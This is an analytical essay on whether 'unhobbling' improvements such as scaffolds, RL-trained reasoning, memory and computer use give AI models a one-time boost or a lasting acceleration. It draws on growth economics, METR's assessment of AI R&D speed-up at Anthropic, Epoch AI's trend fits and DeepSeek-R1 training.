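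The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues the opposite, that much of the recent improvement in practical work came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's scaffold is almost certainly worse. METR's results contradict the claim about its scaffold for tasks that an agent does alone. Claude Code and Codex could still account for much of the improvement in practical work, because programmers mostly use them interactively. METR noticed this mismatch in its own runs, where GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help even though there was no user.

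*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger effects. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five recent models in the ReAct scaffold and in two scaffolds that make a plan first. Contrary to Starace's prediction before the runs, the scaffold did not matter less for stronger models. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's score by up to 28 points, and Opus gained more from planning than two weaker Anthropic models did. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points.

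Three details weaken this evidence against absorption. The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. ReAct also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds. Most importantly, Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A scaffold that makes the model plan first may have been making up for the missing reasoning, so the gap might well shrink with reasoning on.

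On balance, the first premise holds for particular prompts and programs. Once a model has absorbed one, supplying it again usually helps little.

### The human standard

Aschenbrenner's list of GPT-4's handicaps describes ways it fell short of a human colleague. The model couldn't use a computer properly, had no long-term memory and couldn't reason through a problem before answering. It also couldn't work on a report for a week, and it had no information about the company using it. He proposed onboarding the model like a new employee, letting it reason for much longer and teaching it to use a computer. The result would be a "drop-in remote worker". By that standard the list is finite, because no handicaps remain once the model can do everything a remote worker can.

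But the list of fixes needn't stop at human parity, because several existing ones give models abilities that no worker has. Gemini 1.5 Pro can hold a million tokens in context at once. One method in Davidson and colleagues' survey has a model write 100 complete solutions to a math problem and submit the one that a separate verifier rates highest. Triframe's parallel copies have no human equivalent either. We don't call people handicapped for lacking these abilities, because everyone lacks them, but a model can still gain from them.

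One could call such abilities enhancements and limit "handicap" to the lack of abilities people have. The list of handicaps would then be finite by definition, but reaching its end would imply nothing about the trend, because a point on Epoch AI's index counts the same whether it comes from a human ability or an inhuman one.

Reaching the human standard could even speed up progress. A model that can do everything an AI researcher does can look for the next improvement itself, and Aschenbrenner thinks millions of such models could plausibly make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

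The stock view does not need the human standard, because it is about a limit on the total gain, not on the number of handicaps. This makes the third premise the most important of the three.

### Why ideas get harder to find

Economists who study growth have a standard equation for research in which the easy discoveries come first:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

$A$ is the stock of ideas found so far. For AI, it can stand for the factor by which better software has multiplied effective compute, so $A = 10$ means a developer now gets from one chip what used to take ten. $dA/dt$ is how fast that stock grows. $L$ is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and $\delta$ is a constant that sets how productive they are. The exponent $\lambda$ is usually between 0 and 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and compete for the same computers. If $\lambda$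 is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles $dA/dt$.

The exponent $\phi$ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It's positive if old ideas help researchers find new ones and negative if finding an idea mainly leaves fewer to find. A trend measured in OOMs depends on proportional growth, so divide both sides by $A$:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{\phi - 1}$$

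If $\phi$ is 1, the last factor disappears and constant effort gives constant growth. If $\phi$ is below 1, that factor shrinks as $A$ rises, so growth slows under constant effort. The table shows this slowdown for $\phi = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, starting from 0.5 OOM a year, which is Aschenbrenner's estimate for algorithmic efficiency.

| $A$ | Growth with constant effort (OOMs a year) | Years to get there with constant effort | Effort needed to keep growing at 0.5 OOM a year |
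|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 16 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 53 | 32 |

Proportional growth slows here even though old ideas help. When $A$ is 100, the same researchers add ten times as much to it each year as they did at the start, but they would have to add a hundred times as much to keep the growth rate constant.

Progress can continue at 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year only if effort keeps growing by 0.25 OOM, or about 78%, a year. If effort grew by only 10% a year, progress would eventually settle at about 0.08 OOM a year, a sixth of the old rate. This is essentially the slowdown that Aschenbrenner predicts for the 2030s.

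The equation doesn't imply a finite stock, however. Even with constant effort, $A$ never reaches a ceiling, whatever the value of $\phi$. Each OOM just takes longer than the one before. Someone who believes in a true stock has to argue that returns fall faster than this, although in practice a wait of 37 years for the next OOM would feel much like exhaustion. (Forecasts that fit S-shaped curves to past progress and predict a plateau assume the faster fall.)

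The reasoning also applies to algorithmic efficiency. If the easiest ideas are found first, efficiency gains should slow too, and progress would depend increasingly on compute alone, which goes further than the argument's conclusion. Yet efficiency in image recognition improved by about 0.5 OOM a year from 2012 to 2021. Aschenbrenner puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks such a trend will suddenly end. He accepts that improvements will become harder to find, but expects developers' investment to keep up for a while, since a threefold gain in efficiency would be worth tens of billions of dollars.

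### AI as part of the research effort

No company can increase its research staff by 78% a year for very long, but AI can supply some of the effort. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code a day as before AI. Anthropic cautions that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies coding agents more than double what an individual researcher gets done.

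A visible speed-up in overall progress takes much more help than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) roughly estimates how much more a developer would need to double its overall rate of progress. Suppose compute and software each used to add 0.5 OOM a year. If compute grows no faster than before, software must now add 1.5 OOMs a year, three times as much. (Cotra uses a range of two to three times.) Software research needs compute for experiments as well as labor. If labor and experiments matter equally, output rises with the square root of labor, so two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the required increase in labor may now be about tenfold.

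A fixed amount of AI help is therefore also a one-time gain. With $\lambda$ and $\phi$ both at 0.5, a tenfold increase in effort at first makes software progress about 3.2 times faster. The remaining ideas then get harder to find, and growth gradually returns to its old rate. In the end $A$ is ten times higher than it would have been, a level shift of 1 OOM. A lasting slope change requires the AI's contribution to keep growing, which it may well do, since a better model is usually also a better research assistant.

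### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had access to Anthropic's records for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It used Anthropic's scores for unreleased models rather than testing them itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR placed each of these models on the timeline by the date when most employees could use it.

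Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised the team. The public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

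That interval covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores. Other reasonable assumptions, for example about how task difficulty is distributed, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

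The unreleased models made METR lean toward a lasting change in pace rather than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and the old pace otherwise, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

An acceleration is consistent with the stock view, because faster research would use up a finite stock sooner. If 4 OOMs of gains from fixes remained, they would last eight years at 0.5 OOMs a year and four years at twice that pace. The index also combines fixes with better base models, so the extra progress may have come mainly from efficiency. But the result is evidence against the claim that good ideas are already scarce, because a company that had nearly run out of them would have gained little from extra effort.

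METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but considers this very uncertain and thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. One researcher interviewed said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That is close to the tenfold increase in Cotra's calculation, but METR treated it as very loose evidence. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

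Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, limits that finding to the next year. If the finding is right, the effort AI adds is for now more than making up for ideas getting harder to find, at least at one company and on tasks with checkable answers.

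Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The removed material includes details of the bottlenecks and the estimates of algorithmic progress, the evidence most likely to show whether each new improvement takes more work than the last.

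## The case that each level of capability exposes new handicaps

Even if each fix takes more work than the last, the gains can continue as long as better models keep exposing new handicaps to fix. The main reason to expect this is that real work needs several abilities at once. An agent that prepares a company's monthly accounts has to reason about the figures, remember what it decided about an odd invoice last month and operate the accounting software. If it forgets that decision, better reasoning won't make the accounts correct. Memory is then the ability most worth improving, and once it is good enough, errors in using the software become the main cause of failure.

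The argument so far describes only a series of bottlenecks, and that series could be short. For unhobbling to be a recurring source of progress, some handicaps must also start to matter only once a model is good enough to be given longer or more responsible work. If an agent handles one month's accounts well, its employer will soon give it the whole year's, and only then find out whether it can tell which discrepancies to raise with the finance director.

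### An example with three abilities

Suppose a task succeeds only if the model gets its reasoning, its memory and its tool use right, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5. If the three are independent, the chance of success is

$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.135$$

A fix that raises tool use to 0.9 brings this to 0.243, a gain of 0.108. But if another fix has already raised memory to 0.9, success starts at 0.405, and the same improvement in tool use takes it to 0.729, a gain of 0.324. The tool fix is worth three times as much because memory is three times as reliable. In general, when success is the product of abilities $a_1, \dots, a_n$, raising one of them by $\Delta$ adds

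$$\Delta \prod_{j \neq i} a_j$$

so each fix is worth more the better everything else is. The formula also shows why the weakest ability deserves attention first. In the original model, an extra 0.1 of memory adds 0.045 to the chance of success, while an extra 0.1 of reasoning adds only 0.015.

The threefold difference is in percentage points, but the tool fix multiplies success by 1.8 whichever fix comes first. Percentage points are probably more relevant to someone deciding whether to hand over the accounts, since a rise from 1% to 1.8% wouldn't change the decision. But a faster trend would require gains that grow when measured in OOMs of effective compute, which the example doesn't show.

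Abilities can also combine in ways other than multiplication. If the weakest ability sets a strict limit, success is 0.3 and better tool use adds nothing until memory improves. In practice, abilities can often substitute for each other, so the weakest one limits success less. An agent that reasons well can sometimes work out what it has forgotten, and a scaffold that supplies a plan can partly make up for a model that doesn't plan.

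The probability of success on any one task can't exceed 1, however strongly fixes reinforce each other. With all three abilities at 0.9, only 0.271 remains to gain, and perfecting any one of them adds just 0.081. The gains can continue only on harder tasks. Suppose the next task also requires the model to set its own priorities, which it does well enough with probability 0.2. Success falls to 0.146, about where it started, and a fix that raises the new ability to 0.9 adds 0.51. The original model had the same handicap, but the same fix would have added only 0.09 to its success on this task.

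Something like this happened with developers' RL environments, which are simulated workplaces where a program grades the model's work. *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that simple environments made sense until early 2025, because agents weren't competent enough for anything resembling a real job. As agents improved, the simplicity became a handicap. The paper compares it to learning software engineering without internet access or virtual machines, using an office chat program that has no search or notifications, and working with no more than two people at once. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu then worked at Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments, so they had a commercial interest in this diagnosis. Mechanize also expects that, as models improve, the tasks it builds will become complex enough to need teams of engineers.

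Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, makes a broader claim of the same kind. He thinks most of the important software innovations in AI work only at large compute scales and are useless at small ones. If so, each further OOM of compute makes some new fixes usable, just as the recurring view requires. (Erdil draws a much gloomier conclusion from this than most supporters of that view.)

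### Aschenbrenner's 2024 list in late 2026

Situational Awareness listed five handicaps in June 2024, before most of the fixes existed, so Aschenbrenner can't have chosen them to suit the outcome. The table gives a rough judgment of what has happened to each.

| Handicap in June 2024 | State in late 2026 | Main means | Complaint that replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No long-term memory | Partly fixed | Saved notes and longer context | Models don't get better at a job by doing it |
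| Can't use a computer | Partly fixed | Models that read the screen, click and type | Visual work lags far behind work on code |
| Little thinking before answering | Fixed | RL that teaches models to reason at length | The thinking takes time and money |
| Only short exchanges | Fixed for software tasks that are easy to check | RL, longer context and coding agents | Poor judgment on open-ended projects |
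| Not personalized | Partly fixed | Company documents and past chats in the context | Models have the documents but don't learn from corrections |

Thinking before answering is the clearest success. Aschenbrenner compared asking ChatGPT for an essay to expecting a person to write one as a stream of consciousness. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard of his forecasts, credits him with predicting a category of model that did not yet exist. OpenAI launched o1 within months, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic added extended thinking to Claude. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% when Aschenbrenner was writing, and by May 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had scored 94.3% with extended reasoning. Better base models presumably account for part of that rise.

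However, thinking before answering makes models slower and more expensive, a problem that models that answered immediately did not have. Erdil observed in 2025 that reasoning models and agents produce many tokens for each token of the final answer or each action. He estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than 10 times faster at the work of Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for researching a question online. He expected AI to become slower and more expensive as people gave it work that involves images, long contexts and many actions.

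Models have also gone far beyond short exchanges, at least in software, and faster than even some professionals expected. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) revisits forecasts for the year that its author, who works at METR, made on January 14. Within a couple of months, the forecasts for software engineering already seemed "much too conservative". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that AIs will reach time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on fairly difficult software tasks, provided the results are easy to check and the work doesn't require many new ideas.

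Critics now complain about those conditions. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues that moving from tasks to whole projects requires fuzzy, high-level skills that are easy to overlook because people use them throughout the working day but never write them on a to-do list. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists AI's continuing struggle to run a business among its seven exhibits, right before a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI.

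Computer use has improved less evenly. In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil said AI systems couldn't even book a flight properly, though he expected them to manage it by the end of that year. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, from 2025, scored 87% on one test of web browsing and 58% on another. METR's time horizons are far shorter for visual computer use than for software, which also suggests that this handicap is only partly fixed.

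Memory and personalization have more or less merged into one problem. Aschenbrenner thought a very long context might be enough to onboard a model. Assistants now keep notes between sessions, and companies connect them to their files and messages, but these measures haven't fully solved the problem. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeats an argument he has made for a year and a half, that models' weak ability to learn makes them less productive. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but can't be his video editor.

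### Old complaints under new names

The complaint that models "can't learn on the job" may be what remains of "no long-term memory" after a partial fix. Aschenbrenner had already described the problem in a footnote to the 2024 essay. He wrote that people turn what they have just read into lasting skills by practicing, but models have no equivalent way to move what they learn from their context into their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. So the complaint that supposedly replaced "no long-term memory" is as old as the original list. The same is true of learning from corrections, which is most of onboarding, and the trouble with computer use is plainly the same handicap as before.

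The only remaining candidates for new handicaps are the cost of reasoning and poor judgment on open-ended projects. One test of whether a handicap is new is whether fixing it would have helped GPT-4. Cheaper reasoning would have added almost nothing, because GPT-4 did so little of it. Better judgment about running a month-long project would have been nearly useless to a model that could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens. Lasting memory would have helped GPT-4's users immediately, so the lack of it is not a new handicap. By this test, perhaps two of the five complaints are new, although someone who described the situation in 2026 differently could easily count one or three.

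A more basic problem with using such a list as evidence is that developers would keep finding new bottlenecks whether the supply of handicaps was finite or endless. Even if there were only ten, fixing one would reveal another that was holding the model back, until all ten were fixed. A succession of bottlenecks supports the recurring view only if harder tasks keep adding handicaps, and if fixing the later ones is worth about as much as fixing the earlier ones. Two new complaints in two and a half years are consistent with that, but also with a finite stock that will last until 2030.

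### Cheap fixes and expensive foundations

A new bottleneck may also take a lot of compute to fix. In the 2025 interview, Patel argued that past fixes had taken surprisingly little. Developers had turned a text predictor into ChatGPT with about 1% more compute, and RL for reasoning also seemed to take only a small fraction of the total. He asked why agency, the ability to pursue a goal through a long series of actions, shouldn't be similar.

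Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize with Erdil, replied that reasoning looks easy only in hindsight. Anyone trying to build a reasoning model in 2015 would first have had to train a base model on tens of thousands of GPUs and tens of trillions of tokens, then make it fast enough to practice on long chains of reasoning. Besiroglu said agency may look just as simple in a few years, but only after years of work on everything it depends on.

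Patel's 1% covers the resources needed for the fix once a suitable base model exists, while Besiroglu's list covers what it takes to get that base model. The two are compatible, and together they fit the version of the recurring view in which fixes multiply the background trend but can't replace it. They also imply that a well-known handicap can go unfixed for years because current models can't yet use the fix.

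Handicaps are also harder to fix when the work is hard to grade. Running code against a set of tests is easy, but Erdil and colleagues point out that it is much harder to grade how well an agent followed a customer's vague request, whether other people can maintain its code, or whether it avoided early decisions that would cause trouble later. People still make similar complaints about agents' work on long projects, which suggests that developers have so far mostly fixed the problems they could score.

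Patel discusses a related objection by Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the work of building AGI is turning fuzzy goals into measures that a model can improve on without gaming them. He answers that some measures capture general ability, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. He adds that methods developed on narrow problems often prove useful elsewhere. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and they first developed reasoning models on high-school math and simple coding problems. These examples are a good reason to expect progress to spread beyond what developers can score. They don't establish how fast it will spread, and it hasn't yet spread far enough for Patel to do without a human video editor.

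### The pessimistic reading

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that solving one bottleneck exposes another, and conclude that full automation is a long way off. Besiroglu told Patel that training compute had grown by about nine or ten orders of magnitude over roughly a decade, while AI had acquired perhaps three big abilities: playing complex games such as Go and Dota, using language, and abstract reasoning, including coding and math. That is about one ability every three years, or every three orders of magnitude. Matching people at remote work might take several more abilities, such as staying coherent over very long periods, acting autonomously and fully understanding images and sound. Yet Besiroglu thought compute could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centers, power plants and chip factories took up a substantial share of world output.

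If three abilities are missing and each takes three orders of magnitude (OOMs) more compute, the total is nine OOMs, more than twice the three to four that remain. At Aschenbrenner's rate of half an OOM a year, the remaining growth would last six to eight years and be enough for only one ability. If each ability takes three years regardless of compute, all three would arrive by about 2034. The conclusion depends heavily on whether new abilities come from compute or research time, and the three past examples can't show which, because compute grew throughout. Erdil's own estimate at the time was around 2045 for an AI that could do everything a remote worker does, and Besiroglu's was about five years earlier.

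Patel also raised the idea of unhobbling with them directly. Besiroglu responded that someone could have made the same argument about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess and Go, by calling it a small general intelligence that only needed some text and context. He said that wouldn't have worked, because developers had to rethink how they trained their models. On this account, models are far from having the missing abilities, and supplying them is a large research project rather than the removal of a handicap.

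Erdil also estimates the inference compute that automation would need. He expects AI to use at least as much computation at first as the human brains it replaces. At $10^{15}$ operations a second per brain, humanity's eight billion brains perform about $10^{25}$. All of NVIDIA's data-center chips together performed about $4 \times 10^{21}$ at the end of 2024, roughly 2,000 times less. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, the total reaches $10^{26}$ in about 20 years, which he takes as a natural default date for automation. That date seems too cautious even on his own assumptions, because $10^{26}$ is ten times the figure for all human brains, and most people don't do remote work.

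He also extrapolates from NVIDIA's revenue. If it kept growing at its long-run rate, in seven or eight years it would reach $20 trillion a year, his estimate of the world's wages for remote work. He expects growth to slow well before then, as it did for internet companies after 2000. He gave full automation of remote work within ten years about a 30% chance.

People who know the same evidence well can interpret it very differently. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports a debate in which Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to transform economic growth, while Matthew Barnett, later his coauthor at Mechanize, expected 10 to 15. According to the summary, they disagreed mainly about whether agency is a much harder problem than specialized intelligence.

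### How the pessimistic case has fared

In 2025, Besiroglu and Erdil proposed a test that is useful now. An AI would have to download a newly released game from Steam, an online game store, and finish it without having seen any guides. Erdil thought AI was still very far from this. He gave the example of Claude playing Pokémon Red, where it got stuck in a cave called Mount Moon for 48 hours, though it could probably have told a player how to get through. This is close to a pure handicap, since the model had the knowledge and failed to apply it. Besiroglu said finishing an unfamiliar game would be a substantial reason to change his mind.

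*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Erdil was a researcher at Google DeepMind and expected AI to be able to beat any game on Steam by the following year. If he is right, AI will have gone from "very far" to success in under three years. Besiroglu allowed about that long for one new ability, but other gaps closed in the same period. In 2025, Erdil complained that no reasoning model had ever come up with a mathematical concept that a mathematician found even slightly interesting. That complaint is now much weaker, although solving a Millennium Prize problem is not the same as inventing a concept.

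This makes the estimate of one ability every three years look too slow. That estimate was always rough, because Besiroglu counted reasoning, coding and math as a single ability. Counting them separately would have given five abilities in the same decade, or one every two years.

Erdil has revised his forecast less than his view of video games. His median for full automation is now 2040, and he gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, puts that chance above 50%. Kokotajlo told Patel that AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that many current limitations, such as the need for so much training data, "will melt away relatively quickly" as progress then accelerates. Erdil sees only a 10–20% chance that, within three years, better AI researchers could sustain such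 an acceleration with roughly the same chips and data.

They disagree about how long each bottleneck lasts. If finding a fix mainly takes thought, millions of AI researchers could reduce the wait from years to weeks. If it takes large experiments or data from real workplaces, the AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for those.

Patel has a different answer to the pessimists, one that doesn't require a separate fix for each gap. He says GPT-6 is still a narrow intelligence but does basically everything far better than GPT-3 did. He expects AI research to produce another improvement of that size in a single year, resulting in systems that are general in the way people are. That would prove the pessimists' dates wrong, but it would also leave fewer handicaps for unhobbling to fix, because better base models would remove many of them before anyone had developed a fix.

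## Whether reasoning models brought a single jump or a faster trend

Reasoning models are the best-documented case of unhobbling, because several benchmarks cover the years before and after they appeared in September 2024. Chain of thought began as a line in a prompt, and repeating the line brought no further gain. Developers then trained models to reason at length by default, and could keep increasing both the amount of RL and the length of the reasoning. This case therefore tests fairly directly whether unhobbling can make the trend faster or only bring a single jump.

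### How RL teaches a model to reason at length

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the fullest public account of the training in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, and gave it no worked examples to imitate. They used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning before its answer. They rewarded the model for correct final answers and for following the template, both checked by a program, but not for the content of its reasoning.

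The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training compares them with one another. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the basic score for attempt $i$ as

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward and $\bar{r}$ is the average for the group. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt scores 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is why Qu's toy models needed at least an occasional success before RL could help them.

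The reward does not depend on response length. But on hard problems, attempts that check a step or try a second approach are right more often, so training reinforces these habits, which take more tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained this way, and its responses grew steadily longer during training. It also suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering its work. Its score on the AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when it took the most common of several answers.

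The model also mixed English and Chinese in the same response and followed detailed instructions poorly. For its main release, R1, DeepSeek started again from the same base model. It fine-tuned that model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and applied RL, then did another round of each.

Guo and colleagues conclude that base models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that unlocking it takes hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined more directly how much of the ability was new. They used RL to train Qwen3-14B on 48,000 math problems, collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training, and grouped the answers by strategy. Searching every possibility and deriving a formula counted as different strategies, but using different notation did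 not. RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, so it mostly narrowed the range of methods the model already used.

About 13% of the trained model's answers were exceptions, using a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster binary search. The base model might have found that method with a few hundred more attempts, so this is only weak evidence that RL taught the model something new.

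### From a prompt to two scaling inputs

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which solved 74% of AIME problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's two charts probably mattered more for forecasting than these scores. They show accuracy rising smoothly with the logarithm of compute, one for RL training and the other for thinking time. Developers could also use inference compute for repeated attempts. A vote among 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scorer to choose among 1,000 raised it to 93%.

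*Situational Awareness* guessed that 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more usable inference compute might be worth about 3 OOMs of training compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses a slightly lower rate of 2 OOMs of training for every 3 of inference. At that rate, 4 OOMs of inference would be worth about 2.7 of training, so the original guess still looks reasonable as an exchange rate.

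The 4 orders of magnitude did not arrive all at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens as its predecessor. That increase is 1.5 orders of magnitude, equivalent to roughly 1 order of magnitude of training compute at Ord's rate.

To estimate how much of the improvement depends on those extra tokens, Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes was its starting point. He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different output lengths and used it to estimate what that model would have scored at the older model's length. The table uses this estimate to divide the total gain into the part that depends on longer outputs and the part that doesn't.

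| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Researchers at Epoch AI had used the same data to suggest a roughly even split. They compared the models with the newer one's thinking turned off, but it still wrote chains of thought about twice as long as the older model's. Ord's method corrects for this difference in length.

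These shares are what one would expect from a new scaling input, because most of the gain disappears when the model runs on the old token budget. RL still matters, because without that training the older model could not have used 30 times as many tokens productively. The comparison covers only one pair of models from one company, and Ord's assumption about the starting point could be wrong, though he thinks any error would strengthen his conclusion.

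### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most careful attempt so far to find out what reasoning models did to the overall trend. It used four measures of capability:

- its own capabilities index, extended back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a math index built from competition problems and from FrontierMath, a set of much harder ones
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

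It then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, $y$ is capability, $t$ is time, and the fit chooses the other quantities.

| Curve | Form | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump, a new rate, or both |
| Line with at most one bend | The fit picks the date | A single change of rate |
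| Log-augmented | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | Acceleration that depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | A rate that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Infinite capability at a finite date |

A flexible curve can always be made to fit old data closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to only the early models, measured the prediction error, then added the next observation and repeated the process. The main test was the average error over the following six months. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only record-setting models or by filling in the days between releases, so that several releases close together wouldn't look like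 a burst of progress. The broad conclusions held in all four.

On the first three measures, splitting models into reasoning and non-reasoning gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a faster trend, improving about two to three times as fast as other models after the jump.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. One possible reason is that the test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a setting that recent RL has not focused on. Another is that the index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which may be too little data to detect a real change of pace.

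The estimate of a two- to threefold acceleration is also less certain than the acceleration itself. Several of the steadily accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. Six months is too short to distinguish a new straight line from the early part of an exponential.

More importantly for the stock view, none of the eight curves can speed up and later slow down, as progress would if it came from a new input with a limit. The study could therefore detect the faster trend, but could not have shown that it was temporary.

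### Why the causes are hard to separate

Within a few months, models began to write out long reasoning, developers put more compute into RL, and users devoted more compute to each answer. If every model with more RL also thinks for longer, a curve fitted to release dates can't show which of the two caused the gains. Epoch AI makes this point about its own split, which it labels "reasoning" only for convenience.

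SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so that 18 months of gains came from post-training and RL. If this is right, better base models can't explain the faster trend at OpenAI in that period. But RL and thinking time grew together. Separating their effects would require versions of one model trained with different amounts of RL, each run at several thinking budgets, and only the developers have those.

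Another approach is to test models without letting them reason in writing. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) found that the time horizon of models tested this way doubled only about every 373 days, compared with 182 days for agents that could write out their reasoning. This fits Ord's finding that most of the gain needs the extra tokens. The pattern may not have lasted, since *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's No-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, far above the earlier trend.

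The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and where developers have focused RL. Epoch AI warns that AI progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

Some direct evidence supports that warning. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, RL on math problems reliably improved math performance, but on many other tasks it made one of their two models, Qwen and Gemma, better and the other worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved Qwen's coding, but not its performance on every other task.

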